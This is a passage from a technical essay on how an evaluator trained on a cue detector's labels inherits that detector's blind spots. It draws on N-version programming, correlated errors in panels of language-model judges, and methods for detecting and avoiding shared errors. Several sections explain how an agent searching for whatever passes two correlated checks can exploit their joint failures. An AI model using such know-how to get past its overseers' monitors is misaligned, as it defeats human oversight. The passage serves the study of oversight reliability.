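If the agent requires agreement, the trained pair does slightly worse than the evaluator alone. The evaluator makes 120 errors, 80 of them false approvals. Adding the smile detector removes none of those false approvals, and it rejects 10 more friends because the detector missed their smiles. With independent errors, the same requirement would remove 64 of the false approvals. It would also reject 46 more friends, which a designer might accept if trusting an enemy is much worse than ignoring a friend.

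An alarm can avoid that drawback because someone can investigate each disagreement and find out who is friendly. The independent pair would raise 230 alarms, which would take a lot of work to investigate, but those alarms would cover all but 20 of the evaluator's errors. The trained pair raises only 30 alarms, and they cover none of the evaluator's errors.

A person who investigated those 30 alarms would find that the evaluator was right every time. That record covers only cases where the evaluator and the smile detector disagree, but the person might reasonably conclude from it that the evaluator can overrule the detector and turn the alarm off.

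### When the agent looks for whatever passes

These figures describe people the agent meets by chance. An agent rewarded when both detectors approve will also start choosing its encounters, by trying different people and situations and returning to the ones that were rewarding. It can exploit an error this way without recognizing it as one.

Suppose the agent can try out ten unfriendly people, picked at random, and keep the company of any who pass both detectors. If each has a 16% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%. If the detectors' errors are independent, each person has a 3.2% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one does falls to about 28%. But if the agent can try a hundred people, that chance rises to about 96% even with independent errors. The average joint-failure rate therefore understates the risk when an agent searches,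 and the gap grows with the number of options it can try.

It also matters whether the agent can repeat the error. If a passing shadow set off the smile detector, the same person probably won't set it off tomorrow. A person who poses a smile can set it off every day, so once the agent finds someone like that, it can stop searching. The person may be searching too, since a con man can try different approaches until the agent trusts him.

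If the two detectors have systematic blind spots that don't overlap, more searching finds only their random errors. So the designer of such an agent needs to know whether any case within the agent's reach reliably fools both detectors. A low average rate of shared errors doesn't rule this out, because such cases may simply have been rare before anyone was looking for them.

### Some cases are hard for every detector

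Keeping the smile detector out of the evaluator's training isn't enough to prevent shared errors. Even detectors that different people build separately tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system goes by the majority of the outputs. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. We can call this the difficulty of *x*. If we choose two programmers at random, independently of each other, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will receive gives

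P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

Independence would predict only the first term, so the variance in difficulty is the excess. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose half of all unfriendly people are clumsy liars, who fool 10% of evaluators, and half are practised liars, who fool 50%. The average difficulty is 0.3 and its variance is 0.04. Two separately built evaluators will both be fooled 13% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

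The excess of joint failures can be large even if failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. Their figures imply that two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence.

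Adding programs can make the vote less accurate. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, a larger panel of programs is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input. Likewise, adding evaluators to a panel gives little protection against a con man who can fool most of them.

The theorem describes an average over programs from one population, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that the same inputs are hard for both programs. If the two detectors use different methods, a case can be harder for one than for the other, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when cases that are hard for one detector tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than independent detectors would.

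The best argument for combining a cue with a concept is that they can fail in different cases. A smile detector fails when a surgeon wears a mask, but an evaluator that has information about the surgeon need not. A flattering lie might mislead the evaluator without changing anything the smile detector responds to. Training the evaluator on smile labels puts this advantage at risk, because it makes the smile detector's hard cases hard for the evaluator too.

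### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all used the same specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and the researchers used different tests for each one so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

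Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If failures were independent, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference from independence was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance.

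Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The second program failed this way only when the first did too, although neither student had learned from the other. Similarly, the goodwill evaluator makes errors only where the smile detector does.

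The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming and poor testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

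In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They could find no published test of whether programs failed independently in the UCLA work. A separate NASA study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, tested independence and also rejected it.

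Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but they offered no controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and said that N-version programming might still be useful.

Another of the critics' objections matters more for a cross-check. They said that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most programs make *similar* errors, since programs that fail in different ways will disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. In an alarm system, however, two different wrong answers are much better than two identical ones. The goodwill agent doesn't get this benefit, because its detectors answer only yes or no and therefore agree whenever both are wrong.

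Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. According to Shape of Code, they used agents from five vendors to write 23 programs in each of three languages, and excluded those that failed the acceptance test. If the errors were independent, we would expect 6 shared failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust, but there were 426, 424 and 424. These counts are so similar that the same few hundred inputs may have caused most of the failures in all three languages. Using several vendors and languages evidently didn't make the errors independent here, although all the programs were again written from the same specification.

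### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and may combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

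These percentages measure how often the models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They therefore give the share of joint failures that a disagreement alarm would miss. The rate varies with the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer errors, so they may not fail together more often overall. But a designer can't assume that replacing both judges with better ones will make their remaining errors more independent.

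Shared errors also distort the scores when one model marks another's answers. A judge counts a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. The smile detector would overrate the evaluator trained on its labels in the same way. If a designer used the smile labels to test that evaluator in the thousand encounters, the evaluator would score 97%, although it is right only 88% of the time.

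Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel loses to shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The panel's *effective votes* are

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

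where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If their errors were independent, *φ* would be 0 and nine judges would give nine votes. If they always erred together, *φ* would be 1 and nine judges would give one. The formula comes from survey statistics. An average of *k* equally correlated measurements varies as much as an average of *n*_eff independent ones.

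The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation in which the same judges erred independently predicted about 94% for the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

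The study's judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on only about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. Treating unanimity as proof would therefore have been a serious mistake. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right just 63.1% of the time. These figures imply that about 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous, so flagging every disagreement would have caught the other 90%. This would have worked reasonably well as a warning for anyone able to check the 68% of all items that were flagged.

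Kohli tested whether ambiguous sentence pairs explain the shared errors by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. This accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. Eckhardt and Lee's theory that shared errors come from difficult items can still be right, because it defines difficulty by how many of the *judges* would fail, and some sentences may be easy for people but hard for language models.

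Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. These results come from classification tasks and from models that are no longer the newest, so the exact numbers may not apply to current panels.

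Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

By the same formula, the smile detector and its evaluator are worse than any of these panels. Their errors correlate at about 0.88 across all 1,000 encounters, so together they provide 1.06 effective votes. The example is invented, and there seems to be no published measurement for a concept evaluator that learned from a fixed cue.

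### Counting the same evidence twice

A designer who doesn't trust a simple vote might combine the detectors' outputs into a probability. If the detectors' errors are conditionally independent, this is easy to do with Bayes' rule. The smile detector approves 90% of friendly people and 20% of unfriendly ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a person is friendly by 4.5. The evaluator approves 92% of friendly people and 16% of unfriendly ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 5.75. Starting from even odds, approval by both raises the odds to about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%.

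In the thousand encounters, however, both detectors approve 450 friendly people and 80 unfriendly ones, so the true probability is 85%, no higher than with the evaluator's approval alone. The smile detector already influenced the evaluator through the training labels, so the calculation counts its evidence twice.

The same problem arises in weak supervision when labelling rules are correlated, like obesity and high blood pressure as signs of diabetes. Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, explain that many systems estimate each rule's accuracy without correct labels by assuming the rules are conditionally independent. If they aren't, the system misjudges their accuracy. Bach and colleagues note that dependencies are common in practice, partly because users deliberately write some rules to reinforce others. Rühling Cachay, Boecking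 and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, report that popular software nevertheless assumes independence by default.

A simple version of such an estimate shows how badly this can go. Suppose the designer adds a third source, a perfect judge of goodwill, without knowing that it is perfect. In the thousand encounters, the smile detector and its evaluator agree 97% of the time. The perfect judge agrees with the smile detector 85% of the time and with the evaluator 88% of the time. For each pair, let *m* be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.94, 0.70 and 0.76. For each source, let *s* be twice its accuracy minus 1. If the sources are conditionally independent and equally accurate on friendly and unfriendly people, the *m* for any two sources is the product of their *s* values. The estimate for the perfect judge is then

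*s*² = 0.70 × 0.76 / 0.94 = 0.57,

which corresponds to an accuracy of 88%. The same method gives the smile detector an accuracy of 97%, when the real figure is 85%, and gives its evaluator an impossible 100.5%. The perfect judge gets the lowest rating of the three because it disagrees with two sources that make the same mistakes. On all 120 conflict cases, those two would also outvote it.

### Learning from the same world and learning from each other

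Most of the measured correlations come from detectors that had something in common, such as similar training data or the same specification. The judges in Kohli's panel didn't have to learn from one another, so each could still make mistakes that the others didn't. The average error rate and correlation in that study imply that when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors had been independent. For the goodwill pair, the figure is 100%, because the smile detector is wrong every time the evaluator is.

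When one detector trains the other, their shared errors are also less accidental. Two models with similar training may happen to share a misconception about contracts but not one about medicine. An evaluator trained on a smile detector's labels tends to copy that detector's systematic errors, which are the errors the evaluator was meant to catch.

If a company retrains one judge on a panel, the other judges keep making the same errors. But if a designer replaces the smile detector with one that fires at relaxed shoulders and trains a new evaluator on its output, the evaluator's blind spots will move from posed smiles to relaxed enemies. If the designer replaces the detector but keeps the old evaluator, it will still treat posed smiles as genuine. The new detector may not, so the two can disagree and set off the alarm. If the designer then retrains the evaluator on the new labels to reduce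 the number of alarms, the two may again agree on their mistakes.

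## How inherited blind spots can be found

A designer who has trained an evaluator on smile labels may have records of thousands of encounters in which both detectors gave an answer but nobody noted the truth. Those records can't show whether the two detectors share a blind spot, because they contain too few numbers to determine all the unknowns.

### Why agreement can't reveal them

Two yes-or-no detectors can give four combinations of answers. In the thousand encounters, both approve 530 people, both reject 440, the smile detector alone approves 20, and the evaluator alone approves 10. The four shares add up to 1, so the designer has only three independent numbers. But there are at least five unknowns: the share of people who are friendly, and each detector's error rates on friendly and on unfriendly people. If the detectors' errors can depend on each other, there are two more unknowns,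 one for each group.

Different situations can therefore produce the same records. Suppose the 80 people with posed smiles had been sincere and the 40 deadpan friends had been hostile. All four counts would stay the same, but the evaluator would have made no errors instead of 120.

Adding a third detector gives eight combinations, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. If the three detectors are conditionally independent, there are also seven unknowns: the share of friendly people and six error rates. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves these equations exactly and finds two solutions. One is the other with friendly and unfriendly people swapped, which turns good detectors into bad ones. To choose between them, a designer needs a further assumption, such as the one in *Estimating the Accuracies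 of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) that most of the detectors are better than chance.

Inherited errors break the assumption that detectors are conditionally independent. According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), detectors may come close to satisfying this assumption if they make their judgments separately, like advisers who haven't talked to each other, or if they use different principles or sources of information. An evaluator trained on smile labels isn't independent of those labels, because it learns from them and can repeat their errors.

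The equations can sometimes show that the assumption of uncorrelated errors is false. If three detectors' errors are exactly uncorrelated in a sample, the solution for the share of friendly people is a ratio of whole numbers, as it must be for any finite group. If the errors are correlated, the solution almost always contains a square root that doesn't simplify. For the smile detector, its evaluator and a perfect judge, the solution is ½ + 7/(9√385), or about 54%. This number is irrational, so it can't be the true share in a group of 1,000 people, and the errors must be correlated.

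However, this test is too sensitive for most purposes. The errors of real detectors are nearly always somewhat correlated, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge, so the square root will appear even when the correlation is harmless. The test also doesn't identify which two detectors share errors.

Medical researchers have tried to identify which two tests make dependent errors when no test can establish for certain who has a disease. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which made dependent errors among sick people. They fitted a model that assumed independence, then used three common checks to find pairs whose results the model didn't explain. Across 504 combinations of settings, the checks identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of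 the time, but wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The fitted model also tended to overestimate how many sick people the dependent tests detected. Those two tests probably largely determined who the model classified as sick, which left the agreement between the other two unexplained.

A designer who added two independent judges to the smile detector and its evaluator could make the same mistake and suspect the judges. The checks worked better when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones, but a designer without labels can't easily tell whether they are.

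Another medical method uses two tests in two populations. The results give six independent numbers for six unknowns, which are the tests' four error rates and the share of sick individuals in each population. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep and goats, says that the tests must be conditionally independent, their error rates must be the same in both populations, and the infection must be more common in one than in the other. The goodwill agent could compare a hotel with a family home, but hotel staff pose smiles more often than relatives do, so the smile detector's error rates would change. The agent's evaluator also wouldn't be independent of the smile detector in either place.

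### Models that allow judges to depend on each other

A larger panel provides enough numbers to estimate some of the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise. For items whose true label is *y*, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

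exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ).

The number *h*ⱼ reflects how readily judge *j* votes yes. *W*ⱼₖ is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. If every *W* is zero, the judges are conditionally independent. If the *W*s are the same for both true labels, they cancel when we compare the labels, and the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for the dependence between judges. If the *W*s differ between the labels, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

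In the researchers' example, three judges vote no, yes and yes. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, while judge 2 rarely votes yes when judge 3 does. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is yes. Accounting for the dependence lowers that probability to 3.8%, because this combination of votes is even rarer when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

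They also tested the method on six language models, which judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were accurate. They estimated the model from the votes alone and used correct labels only to score the results.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both labels | Ising model, separate dependence for each label |
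|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Balasubramanian and colleagues presented results from a larger panel. Both Ising models again did better than the weighted vote on all three tasks, but the simpler one scored slightly higher on summaries, at 80.6% against the other's 80.1%.

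A cross-check with two detectors is too small for this approach. With *K* judges and separate dependence for each label, the model has *K*² + *K* + 1 unknowns, while the votes provide 2^*K* − 1 independent numbers. Two detectors therefore provide 3 numbers for 7 unknowns. The counts are first equal at five judges, with 31 of each, and six judges provide 63 numbers for 43 unknowns. Even with enough numbers, the solution may not be unique.

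The method also assumes that the dependence comes from pairs of judges, and there is no proof yet that the approximate fitting procedure finds the best rule. The goodwill agent faces a more serious problem, because the model only looks for a hidden division into two groups that explains the votes. If most of the panel responds to smiles, that division may be between people who smile and people who don't. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the results on a small labelled set, whose labels would have to be independent of the smile detector.

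### Building conflict cases

A more direct test is to collect conflict cases, get independent labels for them and run both detectors on them. The labels can come from what people later did, such as whether they repaid a loan. The designer could also hire actors and assign their intentions, although an actor playing a con man may be easier to spot than a real con man.

Language research shows how much ordinary tests can miss. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports experiments in which BERT, an older language model, learned to decide whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored above 80% on ordinary test pairs but only about 52% on HANS. The paired sentences in HANS share many words whether or not one implies the other, so a model that relies on shared words does badly.

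A small number of conflict cases can reveal a large blind spot. If both detectors fail together on 10% of hostile people who smile, testing 29 of these people gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. The evaluator in the thousand encounters classifies every posed smile as friendly, so a single conflict case would reveal its blind spot.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes many more cases. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

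*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With no joint failures in 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. One joint failure would raise it to about 1.6%. The designer would need about 3,000 cases without a joint failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of case tested. If posed smiles were as common as in the thousand encounters, a random sample of 300 encounters would contain only about 24, and a clean result on those would still allow a failure rate of up to 12%. If the 300 cases included 60 from each of five kinds of conflict, the limit for any one kind would be about 5%. The cases must also be independent, so 300 photographs of the same actor are much weaker evidence than photographs of 300 people.

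Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for an agent that can search. At that rate, if 100 hostile people smile, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them passes both detectors.

### Changing the cue and the concept separately

Conflict cases show where the detectors fail, but not always why. The smiling con men in a test might also be better dressed than the friends, and the evaluator might be responding to their clothes. To separate these explanations, a designer can change the smile while keeping the person's intentions and conduct the same, then change the intentions and conduct while keeping the smile. The designer runs each detector on the versions before and after each change and records how much its output differs.

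A smile detector should respond only to the first change, while the concept evaluator should respond mainly to the second. A stranger's smile is some evidence of goodwill, so the evaluator can take it into account, but it should give smiles little weight when the agent already knows how the person behaves.

The result can be clear, as it is for the two evaluators from the thousand encounters. One was given faces as well as conduct, and the other was given only conduct. The table shows the change in each one's estimated probability.

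| Change | Evaluator that sees faces | Evaluator that sees only conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly person starts smiling | +0.98 | 0 |
| An unfriendly person starts smiling | +0.95 | 0 |
| A smiling person becomes friendly | −0.02 | +0.70 |
| An unsmiling person becomes friendly | −0.05 | +0.70 |

The evaluator that takes faces as input responds almost entirely to the smile. When the person becomes friendly, its output moves slightly in the wrong direction, because it has learned how often the smile detector makes random errors in each group.

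Comparing two versions of the same scene also removes most of the variation between people, so the designer needs fewer scenes than when comparing strangers. But it is hard to change one feature without affecting others. Editing a smile into a photograph may also alter the eyes or make the picture look artificial. Intentions are even harder to isolate, because a person with different intentions usually behaves differently. An edit may also change what the agent infers. If a known enemy suddenly smiles, the agent might infer that they have made peace, changing the concept as well as the cue.

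### Searching for shared features that nobody has named

These tests work only if the designer already suspects smiles. An evaluator trained on cue labels may also have learned to rely on whether a person is at the front desk, or on some other correlate that nobody has considered. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for such features in text classifiers.

Their method, UNMASK, has three steps for finding and testing features:

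1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs every pattern on the training data and keeps those that go with a particular label. They must do so again in a separate part of the data, which removes many coincidences.
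3. The program checks whether the classifier actually uses each pattern. It first looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it, which are natural conflict cases. If the classifier still favours the usual label there, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A second language model checks the edit, and the program measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

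The researchers tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap and the use of negation. BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. The odds of one pattern appearing were ten times higher in examples labeled "contradiction" than in other examples, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a detector has learned to use it.

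Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on online comments in which other researchers had marked eight identity groups. The search didn't use those marks, but it found patterns that covered six of the groups, missing only "male" and "female". They then used the patterns to retrain BERT's final layer. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity group and label rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as the 70% earlier researchers had achieved with hand-marked groups. This suggests that the patterns captured much of what caused the errors.

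For the goodwill agent, the most relevant data came from RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for testing *reward models*, which are learned value signals. The researchers searched it and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlated with people's preferences in some parts of the data. But they didn't test a reward model here, so the results show only which shortcuts a model could have learned.

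A designer couldn't find this blind spot just by running UNMASK on smile labels. The step that looks for conflict cases would treat a posed smile as correctly labelled "goodwill", so it would find almost no examples where the smile and the label disagree. An optional filter also discards patterns that cover nearly all examples of a label, on the assumption that they are part of its definition. In the thousand encounters, 96% of the people whom the smile detector approves are smiling, so this filter might discard the feature the designer needs to find. The designer would need independent labels for the search, and anyone checking that an edit has left the person's attitude unchanged would need them too.

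UNMASK also can't find a pattern that its language model doesn't propose or can't write as code, such as a vague similarity of style. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 preserved the correct answer. When several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate how much the classifier relied on any one of them.

### Similarity scores that correct for accuracy

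A designer choosing a pair from several possible detectors would be helped by a single number for how similar their mistakes are. The agreement rate is a poor measure of this, because two detectors that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases even if their errors are independent.

*Error consistency*, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let *c*_obs be the share of cases where both detectors are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, independent errors would give

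*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Error consistency is the excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

*k* is 0 if the detectors' errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the thousand encounters, the smile detector is right 85% of the time, its evaluator is right 88% of the time, and they agree 97% of the time. This gives *c*_exp = 0.766 and *k* = 0.87. An equally accurate evaluator whose errors never overlapped with the smile detector's would have a *k* of −0.15.

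The calculation requires correct accuracies. If the designer treated the smile labels as the truth, the smile detector would appear to be 100% accurate and its evaluator 97%. Both *c*_obs and *c*_exp would then be 0.97, so *k* would be 0 and the two would look independent, even though the detector shares every one of the evaluator's errors.

With more than two possible answers, error consistency has another weakness, because it treats two different mistakes as agreement. It also ignores how confident the detectors are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA, to fix both problems. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions replaces *c*_obs. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of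 *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *m* options, the expected agreement is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1).

The rest of the formula is the same as for error consistency. The two measures are identical for yes-or-no detectors that give only definite answers.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with four options. Both are right on 60 questions, both are wrong on 20, and each is right alone on 10. Error consistency is 0.52 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.58 if they choose the same wrong option on all 20 questions they both miss, 0.48 if they do so on 15 of them, and 0.17 if they never do. An alarm that flags differing answers would catch all 20 shared failures if the models never chose the same wrong option, and none if they always did, so CAPA is the better guide to whether such an alarm will work.

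Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine language models as they judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The bias extended to similar models from other companies, so choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough to avoid it.

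The researchers also tested what happens when a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. Across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, the student gained more when its mistakes before training were less like the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between student and teacher.

One of their results comes close to a direct count of inherited errors. They looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but that the student's model could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained on the teacher's labels got 72% of these questions right and 28% wrong. Some of those errors may be the students' own rather than inherited, but on two-answer questions they would still match the teacher's.

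Discouragingly, among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty explained little of this. Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own data. The tests were multiple-choice and the models are now old, and Goel and colleagues say their correlations don't prove that similarity causes the problems with judging and training.

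### When the labellers share the mistake

Even with independent labels, all these tests can miss a correlate that nobody thinks to vary and that also misleads the labellers. For example, polite people smile often, so an evaluator trained on smile labels may learn to treat politeness as a good sign. People who label recordings of the encounters may do the same, even though they have never seen the smile detector's output.

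Suppose a polite con man smiles at the agent. Both detectors and the labellers approve him, so the designer counts a joint failure as a success. If all the hostile actors in the conflict cases were rude, 300 clean results don't show whether the evaluator would catch him. Adding or removing his smile doesn't test how the evaluator responds to his manners. UNMASK might produce "says please" as a candidate pattern, but it would find few conflict cases, because the labellers marked polite people as friendly. Error consistency and CAPA would also come out too low, for the same reason that smile labels made the smile detector and its evaluator look independent.

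Comparing labels based on different information could expose the mistake. One labeller could watch the recording while another saw only what the person did over the following months. If they often disagreed about polite people, the designer would know to vary politeness in the next set of conflict cases. But records of conduct are slow to collect and miss some hostile people, since a con man who never gets a chance to steal will have the same record as a friend.

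## Keeping the cue out of the concept evaluator's training

Independent labels can reveal an inherited blind spot, but they are slow to collect and can contain the same mistake. A designer would do better to prevent the evaluator from learning the smile detector's mistakes by choosing which inputs the evaluator receives, where its labels come from and when it learns.

### Hiding the face

In the thousand encounters, the evaluator that saw only people's conduct got every case right. Real conduct is only partial evidence of attitude, but hiding the face from the evaluator can still lead it to rank people correctly.

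Let *v* be the evaluator's view, here the record of what a person has done, and let *g*(*v*) be the true probability that someone with that record means well. Let *A* be the smile detector's hit rate, the share of friendly people who set it off, and *B* its false-alarm rate, the share of unfriendly people who do. Suppose the detector and the record are conditionally independent. *A* and *B* are then the same for every record. Among people with record *v*, a share *g*(*v*) are friendly and the rest are not, so

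P(detector fires | *v*) = *A* × *g*(*v*) + *B* × (1 − *g*(*v*)) = *B* + (*A* − *B*) × *g*(*v*).

With enough data, an evaluator trained on the smile labels learns to output this quantity. If *A* is greater than *B*, the output rises with *g*(*v*), so the evaluator ranks people correctly even though many of the labels are wrong.

The outputs are still not probabilities of goodwill. In the thousand encounters, *A* is 450/500 = 0.9 and *B* is 100/500 = 0.2, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An agent that trusts everyone above 0.5 will trust some people who are more likely to be hostile than friendly. The correct threshold is 0.55, or 0.83 if the agent requires a 90% probability of goodwill. The designer needs *A* and *B* to calculate these thresholds, and finding them normally requires independent labels. If some records leave no doubt about a person's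 attitude, the evaluator's highest and lowest outputs give *A* and *B*, but the designer needs independent reason to believe that such records exist.

The ranking stays the same even if most hostile people smile. If *B* is 0.6, every output is between 0.6 and 0.9, so an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would trust everybody. With the correct threshold of 0.75, it would make the same decisions as before. But the outputs for friends and enemies are now closer together, so the designer needs four or five times as many encounters to separate them equally well.

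Hiding the face also makes the cross-check useful again. If the evaluator wrongly approves about 10% of unfriendly people because of misleading records, and the detector wrongly approves about 20% because they smile, then both approve only about 2%, provided the errors are independent. The agent loses little information by hiding faces from the evaluator, because the smile detector already uses them.

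### When the same thing shows in the face and the record

The formula fails if something in the record also predicts the detector's mistakes. Suppose the record includes people's jobs, and hotel clerks have to smile at work. Unfriendly clerks set off the detector 80% of the time, unfriendly guests 10%, and friendly people in either group 90%. A clerk whose conduct suggests a 30% probability of goodwill then gets an output of 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.83. A guest with an 80% probability of goodwill gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. The evaluator ranks the clerk higher even though the guest is more likely to have goodwill, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

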